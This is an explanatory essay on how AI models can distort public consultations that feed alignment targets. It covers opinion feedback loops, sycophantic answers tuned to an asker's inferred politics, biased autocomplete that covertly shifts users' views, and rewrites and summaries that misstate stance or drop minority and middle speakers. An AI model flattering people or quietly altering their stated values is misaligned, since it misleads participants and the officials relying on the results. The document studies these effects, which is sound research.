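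People can approve every step of a process without approving the result. McKelvey's theorem shows that a group can vote for every move in a sequence and end with an outcome that all its members consider worse than an available alternative. Participants can likewise accept their own cards and vote on three stories each without accepting the whole graph. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge some of the gaps. They didn't ask whether participants thought the right group had been consulted, and they say that full output legitimacy would depend on what the public thinks of a model trained on the graph and of its effects on society.

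### When does a small bias stay small?

Some bias is tolerable in any consultation. A 2-point bias makes no practical difference when 70% of people support a proposal, but it can reverse the result when 51% do. If organisers know roughly how large the bias could be, they can compare it with the margin and say when the result is too close to call.

That approach assumes that the model's bias acts only once. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied what could happen if people keep communicating through a biased model. In their mathematical model, each person's opinion is a weighted average of their original view and the views their contacts appear to hold, and an AI system alters how those views appear. The effect is as if everyone had one extra contact in common, whose opinion never changes.

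Take an opinion scale from 0 to 100, with the public's average at 40 and an AI system that moves every message 10% of the way towards 60. Its immediate effect is 2 points. People then respond to the altered messages, and the system alters their responses in turn. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the eventual effect is

final shift = immediate shift × (1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)*k*),

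where *λ* is the weight that people give to their original view and *k* is how far the system moves each message, here 0.1. If people give their original view a weight of 30%, the shift grows from 2 points to 3.8. If they give it only 10%, the shift reaches 9.5.

The researchers also simulated opinions about abortion on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, with 60% of them using a model to edit their posts. The final shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the immediate shift. It was greatest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the model favoured the minority. Nobody has observed such a shift in practice. A bias can grow in this way only if the result comes back to the people who produced it, and participants in the moral graph trial took part only once.

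### When the result trains the next model

An alignment target could influence the values that developers collect for the next one. People's values shape a chatbot, people talk to it, and developers consult them again before training its successor. Machine learning researchers call the general problem performativity. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how a deployed model influences its environment, and the changed environment supplies the data for retraining.

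Bias in such a loop does not always build up over time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the public's position on some question is 40 and the model's is 60. If each new model's position is 80% the public's and 20% the old model's, the next model's position is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44. The gap between the model and the public falls from 20 points to 4, then to 0.8, and soon becomes negligible.

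Now suppose that the public also moves 10% of the way towards the current model in each round. The gap closes even faster, but the two meet at about 42.2, so the public has permanently moved by more than 2 points. In a third version, the public stays at 40, but each round adds a new lean of 2 points, perhaps because a model with the same bias conducts the interviews every time. The gap then never closes but settles at 2.5 points, because each round leaves a fifth of the previous gap (0.5) and adds 2 points.

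| Round | Reuse only: model | Public moves 10%: public | Public moves 10%: model | Fresh lean of 2 points: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 44 | 42 | 44 | 46 |
| 2 | 40.8 | 42.2 | 42.4 | 43.2 |
| 3 | 40.2 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 42.6 |
| Long run | 40 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 |

Reuse alone therefore doesn't lock in a bias, but influence on the public or a renewed lean does. The size of the lasting effect depends on the public's share of each new model. If that share were 30% instead of 80%, the public would end up 5 points from where it started in the second version, and the gap in the third would settle at 6.7 points. When influence and a renewed lean act together, the model and the public both keep moving. After the first few rounds, the gap between them stays at about 2.2 points, and the public moves another 0.2 points in the model's direction each round.

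The illustration leaves out anything that might draw people back to their earlier views, such as experience, argument or evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) includes evidence in a more formal model. Each person keeps making independent observations of some fact while also learning from an AI system that learns from everybody. People treat the system's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice. The group becomes permanently confident in something false if the number of people, multiplied by the system's trust in each person and by each person's trust in the system, is greater than 1. With 100 people, trust just above 0.1 in each direction is enough. If the product is 1 or less, the independent observations lead everyone to the truth.

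Evidence from real conversations is only suggestive. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations between users and versions of ChatGPT, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what people wrote. On their main measure, variety turned downwards at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Over the whole year, however, it fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six estimates showed a decline after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain what caused the drops. People may also write about fewer subjects without changing their minds about any of them.

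In Qiu and colleagues' simulations, one hundred simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority that had learned its views from them, and the group converged on an extreme position on all four topics. This more dramatic result deserves caution for a different reason, which is that GPT-4.1-Nano played both the people and the authority. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* that language models in conversation tend to drift towards an opinion that depends on the model and the topic. Allowing for that drift reduced the error in their estimates of average opinion by up to 88%. Some of the convergence that Qiu and colleagues saw could therefore come from the model's own bias, repeated in every round, rather than from the feedback between the people and the authority.

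Different models may also learn from different groups of people. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. Törnberg and colleagues trained identical copies of three models on simulated feedback, with 90% of each copy's feedback coming from one party. The copies then gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree.

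In a smaller test with one model, two copies disagreed on 31.9% of questions when each learned from its own audience, and on 3.8% when both learned from the whole population. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but disagreement fell steadily as they mixed in more feedback from the general public. A moral graph built from a representative sample could offer developers the same benefit as pooled feedback. But if several companies trained on that graph, any bias in the model that built it would reach all of their systems.

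## Can a model change what people say they value?

A model can bias a consultation by influencing the people it interviews or by altering their words. Ruth, the bus driver who disliked nagging, might leave an interview caring more about patients' independence than she did before. Or her views might stay the same while the model writes down something slightly different. Comparing the written version with the transcript can reveal a bad paraphrase, but not that the interview changed Ruth's mind, because the transcript would then match the written version.

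### How an interviewer can shift an answer

The wording of a question can favour one answer. "How should an assistant respect someone's decision to stop?" assumes that the decision deserves respect, while "How should an assistant keep that person safe?" assumes that the person is in danger. Ruth could answer both honestly and seem to hold a different value each time. The model's choice of follow-up questions adds to the effect. Suggesting answers is even riskier. If the model asks "So it's really about trust?", agreeing takes less effort than finding her own words, and the model then records her "yes" as her view.

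Researchers call it sycophancy when a model flatters people by agreeing with whatever it takes them to believe. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) put survey questions to six leading models and changed only how the asker was introduced. On the 500 questions that most divided Americans by party, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70–77% of the time when the asker gave no introduction. That fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

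That experiment had no human respondents, so it doesn't show that flattery changes anybody's mind. If flattery does change minds, a flattering interviewer would reinforce the views conservatives and progressives already hold, and the average might hardly move while people came to look further apart. But a model that knows nothing about the participant has to guess. When asked which answer an unidentified person wanted to hear, the six models picked the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. An interviewer that made the same guess about every participant could push the results consistently in one direction.

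### Experiments with opinionated writing assistants

The best evidence that models can shift people's stated opinions comes from writing assistants that researchers biased on purpose. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some of them had an AI assistant that favoured social media or opposed it. Their paragraphs took the assistant's side twice as often as those of people writing without AI, and they also reported sharing its opinion significantly more often.

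*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in March 2026) followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people. Participants wrote about contested issues while an AI assistant suggested biased completions for their sentences. Their answers in a survey afterwards moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of its bias. *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, puts the shift at roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 and reports that people's views shifted even when they didn't accept the suggested text.

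Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed people's views more than ready-made arguments did, so the arguments alone don't explain the shift. The researchers attribute this to people in effect writing the biased view themselves, which can change what they believe. That explanation fits less well with the people who rejected the suggested text but whose views shifted anyway.

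*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) suggests how a model might change what people say they value. Bhat interviewed 19 people about writing with AI and traced the ideas in 1,291 writing sessions. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them became a central part of the work, which left people less room to come up with their own ideas. Even a rejected suggestion can set the subject. The writers still felt in full control, because in principle they could always edit the final text. Participants who review a model's draft of their values are in much the same position.

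Still, the half-point shift came from an assistant that its designers had told to take a side and that offered to finish people's sentences. An ordinary AI interviewer asks questions and has no such instruction. These experiments show that a model can shift people's views without their noticing, but they don't measure how far a typical interview shifts them.

### What studies of AI interviewers have measured

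Research on interviews led by models hasn't filled that gap, because it has mostly measured how much people say, how detailed their answers are and how they feel about the experience. In the pilot study for *AInterviewer* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 40 people to a trained human interviewer or a model, both using a chat window. People wrote more per interview with the model, largely because it produced questions faster. The comparison didn't test whether people expressed different opinions to the model than to a human.

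*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) is also about data quality and respondents' experience. The literature review in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) reports that the approach produces more specific and better-explained answers, but takes more effort and leads more people to drop out. It also cites a study of telephone interviews in which respondents skipped fewer questions than on a web form, but the model was more likely to ask leading ones. Leading questions are a reason to suspect bias, but to measure it, researchers would have to show which answers the questions favored and how much they changed people's responses.

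*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which more conversational chatbots got people to disclose more about themselves, but also slightly increased social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that sound good. This bias shifts answers towards what seems respectable, not necessarily towards the model's own opinions. It would still matter in a study of values, because almost every answer that sounds good is also a plausible value.

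*When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looks most closely at how a model behaves as an interviewer. A voice version of GPT-4o interviewed 15 students about their use of AI, and the researchers classified each of its 428 turns. The model asked for an example or more detail in only 4.9% of them. It was instructed to ask one question at a time, but 28.7% of the turns that contained a question contained several. Participants often answered only the first, so the order of a model's questions may determine which ones get answered. The model also often evaluated answers instead of acknowledging them neutrally. If a model praised Ruth's remark about nagging but only acknowledged her remark that somebody ought to know, she might reasonably conclude that nagging was the point worth pursuing. But the study had no second interviewer for comparison, so it can't show whether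 the praise changed anyone's answers.

To measure influence, researchers could randomly assign people to interviewers with opposite leanings, then ask everyone the same attitude questions. The pilots so far are too small for this. If answers on a 1–5 scale have a standard deviation of 1.2 and researchers accept the usual 5% risk of a false positive, a study with 20 people per interviewer would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 1.1 points, roughly twice the shift that the biased writing assistants produced. Detecting half a point with the same reliability would take about 90 people per interviewer, and a quarter of a point about 360, both of which are ordinary sample sizes for a survey experiment.

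### When the model changes the words

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested rewriting alone, without participants. They used nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. They gave the models human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, feminism and nuclear energy. Some were Twitter posts to improve, and others were single-sentence arguments to turn into posts. The researchers told the models to keep "the user's voice and meaning". They worded each request in three ways and ran each version five times.

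They then scored the opinion in each text from 0 ("against") to 1 ("in favour"). For every topic, they calculated the average embedding of each side from texts that people had already labelled. A new text scored close to 1 if its embedding was much nearer to the supporters' average, and close to 0 if it was much nearer to the opponents'. The final score combined five embedding models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. The bias of a rewrite was its score minus the original's.

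For Google's gemma-3-12b-it, the average shift was statistically significant on all six Twitter topics. It was towards support for abortion, feminism, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and towards opposition to atheism. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, though a few combinations of model and topic had no significant shift.

Tone may explain why a model moves posts towards both Clinton and Trump, which simple partisanship would not. People who ask for a more polished or engaging post tend to get a warmer one. A warm post about a politician usually reads as support, and a warm post about religion can sound devout. Even if tone is the whole explanation, the opinions expressed in participants' posts would still have changed.

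Those averages leave out any rewrite that ended up on the other side of the debate, because the researchers thought users would be unlikely to post it, and these reversals were counted separately. The table shows how often the Google model and gpt-5.6-luna, the only proprietary model tested, reversed texts from each side.

| Topic | Gemma: against became in favour | Gemma: in favour became against | GPT: against became in favour | GPT: in favour became against |
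|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |

The GPT model reversed far fewer posts about feminism, and its reversals were less lopsided, though they still went mostly towards "in favour". Its reversals on atheism leaned slightly in the opposite direction to Gemma's. A user would easily notice some reversals. For example, a small Llama model was given a post with the hashtag "AbortionIsMurder" and returned one with "ProChoice". The smaller shifts are more worrying in a consultation, because a participant could easily approve them.

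An organiser could predict these shifts only partly by asking a model for its opinions. Tsirtsis and colleagues had each model complete a statement about each topic beginning "I believe that", and scored the results in the same way. The correlation between a model's stated opinion and the shift it introduced was .41, which in a simple linear fit accounts for only about 17% of the variation. On atheism, the stated opinions would have misled the organiser, because the models' statements were positive but the models still tended to move people's posts against it.

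### The pull towards a neutral point

The researchers describe rewriting with a simple formula:

*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*v*

Here *x* is the opinion in the original text and *f*(*x*) is the opinion after rewriting. The model's neutral point is *v*, an opinion that rewriting leaves unchanged. The number *m*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the original opinion that remains, so a lower *m* means a stronger pull towards *v*.

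If someone is fairly strongly against a proposal, at *x* = 0.2, and a model has *m* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.6, one rewrite gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24. A second gives 0.9 × 0.24 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.276, and a third gives about 0.31. An interview answer could plausibly go through three rewrites, as a model turns it into a short statement, merges that with similar statements and then summarises the group. Each rewrite would look faithful to anyone who compared it only with the previous version.

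The formula also implies that people will seem to agree more than they do. Someone at 0.8 would move to 0.78 after one rewrite and 0.75 after three. Two people who started 0.6 apart would be 0.44 apart after three rewrites, even though neither had changed their mind.

The formula is a simplification. Nobody has shown that a second rewrite pulls a text as strongly as the first, and a text already in the model's style may change less. A pull towards a position near the middle also can't explain every rewrite. One mildly feminist post went from 0.70 to 0.97, which would require a neutral point close to 1. For their simulations of social networks, Tsirtsis and colleagues replaced the straight line with curves estimated from the actual rewrites.

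### How far can we trust the scores?

The scoring method picked the correct side for 86.6% of human-written Twitter posts, but only 81.6% of those on feminism, a topic with some of the most lopsided reversals. Random mistakes at that rate wouldn't make reversals in one direction many times more common than in the other, but a consistent mistake could, if polished prose resembled one side's posts. The researchers checked that the method worked across two kinds of human text, but they didn't have people judge the models' rewrites, and they recommend involving human participants in future studies.

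The score also measures how confident the method is about which side a text takes, which isn't the same as how strongly the writer feels. One post in the atheism set read "He became a slave to the cross that men could go free!" and scored 0.17. A rewrite about gratitude for the same sacrifice scored 0.05. The rewrite is more explicit, but it's hard to see why its writer would be more opposed to atheism.

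A further test supports the method. When the researchers told Gemma that it held conservative or liberal views, its shifts changed in the expected directions. Its lean in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed as the instructions became more conservative. So the scores respond to real differences in stance, but two texts with the same score may still express different opinions, and readers may not notice a small difference between scores.

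In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to give their opinions on three political proposals each, first as a rating, then as bullet points and finally as a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from one of those versions, and the participant edited it until it reflected their view. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing where they came from.

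The AI versions made people seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale than their own writing did, and 7.8 points more confident. They also made people seem less angry, more optimistic and better educated. When two of the models had significant effects on the same rating, the effects went in the same direction. The changes were largest when the model had only a rating or bullet points to work from, and roughly half as large when it had the whole paragraph. In a consultation, people who give short answers would be most at risk of being misrepresented, because the model has to supply more of the text.

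These results seem to conflict with *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), which found that heavy use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question. But the tasks were different, since Röttger and colleagues' models started from an opinion the writer had already given. A model might sharpen a view that somebody has stated and steer towards neutrality when they haven't settled on one. Abdulhai and colleagues also had models revise essays from 2021 and found significant changes in meaning even when the models were told to correct only the grammar.

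### When is a change help, and when is it distortion?

Ruth may never have thought about what an AI assistant should do when someone stops taking their medication, and she will form part of her view as she talks. A good question might help her realise that she minded the nagging because it led to lying, and she might be grateful for the question. If every change a question causes counted as distortion, no interview could elicit anything.

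Approval is too weak a test of whether an AI paragraph represents someone's views, because the paragraph can state their reasons more clearly while misrepresenting how strongly they hold their opinion. Röttger and colleagues' writers edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. When they preferred it, just over half said that it reflected their opinion better. Yet the AI made their political views seem more extreme, which most of them didn't want.

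The extremity that the model adds is difficult to remove. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance had no significant effect. The researchers then had the model produce several drafts and automatically selected the one that readers would probably place closest to the writer's own text. This cut the extremity by more than half, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI version fell from 58.9% to 48.8%, probably because the selected drafts made the writers seem less confident, clear and knowledgeable.

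One possible criterion is whether people still endorse a statement after a delay. If Ruth agreed out of politeness or tiredness, two weeks should be enough for that to wear off. The check works better if she restates her view in her own words before she sees the model's version again, since otherwise she may only recognise a text she has already approved. This criterion isn't fully reliable, because someone who has moved half a point without noticing could sincerely defend the new position two weeks later, and people can also forget a real insight in that time.

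Another question is whether interviewers with different leanings get the same result. Suppose researchers randomly assign 600 people to two interviewers, one that leans towards independence and one that leans towards safety. If 52% of one group and 50% of the other end up with a value about independence, the leaning made little difference. If the figures are 65% and 40%, the choice of interviewer accounts for 25 points. This could happen without anyone being misled, because many people, like Ruth, hold both values, and each interviewer may have found one that was really there. The distortion comes from reporting only the value that one interviewer found. Researchers also have to choose opposing leanings deliberately, since ordinary models may lean the same way.

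A third possibility is to tell people about the influence and see whether they still agree, but the evidence is discouraging. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias beforehand and told others afterwards, and neither reduced the shift. This surprised Williams-Ceci, who told Neuroscience News, in *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, that such measures can protect people against misinformation. Röttger and colleagues tried warnings such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme" on 669 new writers. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often the writers edited the text or preferred it. People who keep their answer after a warning may truly agree with it, or the warning may not have helped them work out what they would have said without the influence.

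Disclosing a model's bias can also make people too dismissive of what it says. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed common economic misconceptions with a model, some of them after reading that it favoured the party they opposed. Perceived bias made the model less persuasive. But if people dismiss a good argument because of who made it, we learn no more about their considered values than if they had accepted it uncritically.

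Comparing interviewers deserves the most weight, because it is the only one of these tests that doesn't rely on the judgement of the person who may have been influenced. It can show how much a group's result depends on the interviewer, but not which version of Ruth's answer is right. Ruth needs to see an alternative to judge that. Organisers could ask her to write down her view before the interview, then show her two statements two weeks later, drafted by interviewers that had pursued different parts of her view. She might choose the statement about respecting people's decisions or the one about making sure that somebody knows, or she might say that she had originally expressed both ideas.

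## Whose views are lost when a model summarises many statements?

Suppose Ruth's statement comes out of the interview with "somebody ought to know" still in it. A model then has to summarise it on one page with everyone else's. The summary can misrepresent the group even if every sentence in it is true, because readers also draw conclusions from what the model left out, which views it merged and which it put first.

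### Two summaries without a false sentence

Imagine that ten people say what an AI assistant should do when someone has stopped taking their medication:

1. "It's their body. Respect the decision."
2. "Ask why they stopped, then leave it."
3. "No lectures. Adults can decide for themselves."
4. "Tell them to ring their doctor, and keep telling them."
5. "Stopping some pills suddenly is dangerous. It has to say so."
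6. "Get them to a doctor before anything else."
7. "Don't nag, but somebody ought to know." (This is Ruth.)
8. "If they're in danger, tell a relative, even if they object."
9. "It must never tell anyone. That's a betrayal."
10. "I stopped because I couldn't afford them. Ask about money."

One model writes:

> Several participants want the assistant to respect people's choices and avoid lecturing or nagging. Others would like it to suggest seeing a doctor. Participants also commented on whether it should involve other people.

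Another writes:

> Several participants want the assistant to protect people by urging them to see a doctor, warning them about the dangers of stopping or making sure that someone else knows. Others would rather it didn't lecture.

The statements support every sentence in both summaries. But each summary opens with one side and describes it in more detail, so an official who read only the first would probably conclude that people mostly want to be left alone, while one who read only the second would conclude that they mostly want protection.

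Neither summary mentions the person who couldn't afford the pills, although nobody else raised that problem. The second summary also omits the person who thinks telling anyone is a betrayal, and it merges Ruth's view with the eighth participant's. Both want someone else to know, but Ruth never said the assistant should override an objection.

The first summary softens the disagreement. The eighth and ninth participants want opposite things, but the sentence about involving other people would be just as true if they had agreed. The summary also weakens "Keep telling them" to a suggestion.

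A view can also disappear because of its place in the list. If a model makes less use of the middle of a long text, statements there could drop out of a summary that would have included them had they come first. Nobody could tell this from the summary alone, but researchers can test for it by shuffling the statements, running the model again and checking whether statements in the same positions are left out.

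A checker has to start from the statements and look for each one in the summary to find these faults. Small and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a model could help by rating how well a summary represents each comment and pointing a human analyst to the comments the summary covers worst. They also planned to ask participants for feedback on the summaries.

### Minority views in DeliberationBank

DeliberationBank is a dataset for testing model-written summaries in this way. It contains responses from 3,000 Americans to ten questions. Five have two sides, such as whether to accept more refugees, and five are open-ended, such as how to improve tipping. Another 4,500 people wrote down their own opinion, read a summary and rated how well it reflected their perspective (its "representativeness"). They also rated how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers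 using it.

The researchers used these judgements to train a small model, DeliberationJudge. Given one person's opinion and a summary, it predicts that person's four ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. They then used it to compare 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' average scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62.

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and identified minorities in two ways. First, they counted participants who said their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. Second, they used software to find opinions with unusual content. The software converted each opinion into an embedding, grouped the opinions by stance or topic, and picked out the roughly 10% with the fewest close neighbours. Both kinds of minority got lower scores for representativeness than everyone else.

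| How the researchers identified the minority | Gap on the effects of tariffs | Gap on how AI has changed people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| Participants said that most people would disagree | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Software found the content unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The two methods picked out mostly different people, with less than 10% overlap. One participant used AI to help ferment kombucha, which was unusual, but didn't feel part of a minority. Another was unsure about tariffs and felt alone in this, although many others were unsure too.

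The researchers also applied the software to all ten original questions. The average gap was 0.036, about half the difference between the best and worst models' overall scores. For random groups of the same size, it was about 0.001. Every model's gap was between 0.031 and 0.040, so choosing a different model would not remove it.

Some of this loss is unavoidable because a short summary has to omit most details, and the kombucha is a reasonable one to leave out. The comparison included no human summarisers, so it doesn't show that models lose more minority views than people would. The instructions were also only to write an overall summary and didn't mention minority views.

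The researchers also didn't test the simplest kind of minority, people on the less popular side of a two-sided question. On tariffs, the software looked for unusual opinions within each side, so some of the "minority" probably agreed with most people about tariffs but had uncommon reasons.

A bigger doubt is how well the judge, DeliberationJudge, predicts people's ratings. The correlation between its predictions and the actual ratings averaged 0.47 across the four criteria. For representativeness it was 0.50, which means the predictions account for only about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. General-purpose models did worse, even when given examples of human ratings. GPT-5 reached 0.42 on representativeness and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.37. But on two new questions about unfamiliar topics, DeliberationJudge's rank correlation with human ratings of representativeness fell from 0.47 to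 0.20, so organisers couldn't simply apply it to their own consultation.

If DeliberationJudge tends to miss unusual opinions that a summary does cover, it will give them low scores, and part of the minority gap will come from the judge. The judge could also make a real gap look smaller, because a weak predictor's scores tend to stay close to the average.

The human ratings could help settle this, because the raters wrote down their own opinions first. Researchers could identify the raters with unusual opinions and compare their ratings with everyone else's.

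### Who drops out of a parliamentary debate?

A summary of a debate has to get each speaker's position right as well as the overall range of views, and standard scoring methods are poor at checking this. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) gives an example in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste of money and Ringo prefers pastries. A common measure of similarity in meaning gave 0.72 to a summary that swapped John's and Paul's positions, but only 0.62 to a legitimate paraphrase.

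They therefore scored each speaker separately. One model wrote the summary, and a different model read only that summary and listed what it attributed to each speaker. The researchers then compared the list with the original speech. In the doughnut example, this lowered the swapped summary's score to 0.50, below the paraphrase's 0.56. Three people who checked the second model's work on 30 speakers judged it 96% accurate.

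The study covered 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates in 2005 and 2006. Each of five models summarised every debate both in one go and in stages. In the fuller staged version, the model first summarised each speech under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal. It then combined the summaries under each heading and wrote the final summary from the combined texts. The table gives predicted scores for speakers at three points in a debate, calculated here from the study's published regression coefficients. In each cell, the first figure is for summarising in one go and the second is for the fuller staged version.

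| Model | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.42 → 0.47 | 0.40 → 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 → 0.38 | 0.17 → 0.26 | 0.22 → 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 → 0.26 | 0.18 → 0.21 | 0.20 → 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.08 → 0.15 | 0.19 → 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.09 → 0.10 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 0.11 → 0.09 |

With Claude Sonnet 4, someone who spoke in the middle of a debate scored less than half as much as the first speaker. Phi-4 and Gemma, the two small models, left out many of the middle speakers completely. The bias was mildest in GPT-5. Cunningham and colleagues describe GPT-5 once as an exception to the bias and once as sharing it, but their coefficients show a small, statistically significant decline from the first speaker to the last.

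Working in stages helped the middle speaker with all five models, but it hurt the first speaker with GPT-5 and both Claude models, and the last speaker with Phi-4 and Gemma. The step that combined the material by type was important. When Phi-4 skipped it and went straight from summaries of each speech to the final summary, the last speaker's predicted score rose to 0.55 while the middle speaker's stayed at 0.08.

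A simple instruction to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not significantly change any model's order bias. It made GPT-5's summaries less faithful to speakers in general, and the middle speaker's predicted score fell from 0.42 to 0.28.

Opening speakers in a real debate often represent a committee or a party group, so a careful human might also give them more space. But importance can't explain why the Claude models favoured the start of a debate while Phi-4 and Gemma favoured the end. Shuffling the speeches would help show whether a speech gets more space because of its position or its importance.

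In DeliberationBank's test of input order, GPT-5-mini and a Qwen model summarised up to 1,000 opinions on each of two topics. How well the summaries represented an opinion didn't consistently rise or fall with its place in the list. Yet the abstract of the paper's current version still warns that models can be biased by input order, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the work as having demonstrated this. The test results don't necessarily conflict with other evidence of order bias, since the models were different and the opinions were separate answers with no speakers to keep track of. An organiser would have to test the particular model and task.

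Language had a smaller effect than speaking order in the parliamentary summaries. Speeches tended to score lower if they were in languages with fewer Wikipedia articles, which the researchers used to estimate how much text in each language a model was trained on. Summarising in stages mostly didn't help. The gap remained when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, though the researchers had expected it to disappear. They suspect that those translations had already lost information, because the Parliament often translated through a third language. Their scoring method may also work poorly for less common languages, so the models may not cause the whole gap.

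Both Claude models covered speeches by left-of-centre groups more fully than other speeches. Phi-4 showed a similar pattern when it summarised in stages, which restored speakers from the middle of the input whom it had otherwise left out. The difference arose mainly because the models omitted more of what other speakers said. They didn't misrepresent those speakers' views or invent claims for them more often.

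The comparison adjusted for speaking order, but not for the length, language or subject of a speech. Left-of-centre speakers might, for example, have made more concrete proposals, which would be easier to summarise whatever the speaker's politics. Researchers could rule this out by using speeches that argue for opposite sides but have the same length and number of points.

### Do newer models or longer inputs help?

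In Small and colleagues' 2023 pilot, Claude could at first read only part of the Bowling Green conversation at a time, so the researchers merged its partial summaries. The merged summary included the vague sentence about comments on the opioid crisis. Anthropic then released a version that could read all the comments together. According to its summary, one group was keener to treat addiction as a health issue and the other was keener on harsher sentences for drug users. The researchers considered this a marked improvement, though they judged it by reading the summaries and didn't score them.

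The length of a summary limits how much space each opinion can get, however good the model is. A 300-word summary has three words per opinion for 100 opinions and 0.3 words per opinion for 1,000. Models' ability to read every statement is no longer the main obstacle. In DeliberationBank, scores rose as models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

Better models seem to reduce bias from speaking order more than bias against minority views. GPT-5 treated early and late speakers much more equally than Claude Sonnet 4 did, whereas all 18 models in DeliberationBank had nearly the same minority gap. Larger models tended to get better overall scores, but the improvement was small and uneven. The newest models in either study date from 2025, so these results may not hold for later ones.

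### Quoting people instead

If a summary quotes participants word for word, the model can't soften their language or make them sound more confident than they were, but somebody still has to choose the quotations. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares ways of choosing a few statements to represent everyone. It uses data from Remesh, a platform where American participants discussed protest and voted on one another's statements, and counts people as unrepresented if they approved of none of the chosen statements.

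On the two most contested questions, picking the most popular statements did no better than picking at random, and sometimes did worse. Popular statements often appeal to the same people, so a second or third one may represent hardly anyone new. Picking statements with support across political groups worked better. Rules based on justified representation, which require that no large enough group with a shared view is left out entirely, generally did best when only two or three statements could be picked. No rule was best on every criterion, because the most widely acceptable statements rarely show the full range of opinion.

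These rules choose statements from votes without interpreting the text, but a model may still be involved. Remesh, for example, uses one to estimate missing votes. Hafid and colleagues found similar results in British data with complete votes, so their conclusions don't depend on those estimates. They also asked GPT-4.1 mini to choose representative statements and copy them exactly. It sometimes returned fewer statements than they requested, even after they reworded the instructions.

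Quotations also have drawbacks. A page of them has room for fewer views, since a paraphrase could cover Ruth and several others in the 23 words of her original answer. Readers might also identify the person quoted, especially if the quotation describes an illness or a family quarrel. And an articulate participant may be quoted ahead of someone who made the same point clumsily. Hafid and colleagues compared quotations only with other quotations, so we don't know whether readers would understand the group better from quotations or from a paraphrase.

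Small and colleagues suggested having a model write the summary and cite particular comments to support its claims, with the report showing how people had voted on those comments. For the ten answers about medication, printing "tell a relative, even if they object" beside "It must never tell anyone" would make the disagreement clear. But readers who saw only those two quotations might think the whole group was divided over telling other people, when seven of the ten never mentioned it. Saying how many people held each view would correct that impression, as long as the numbers were right.

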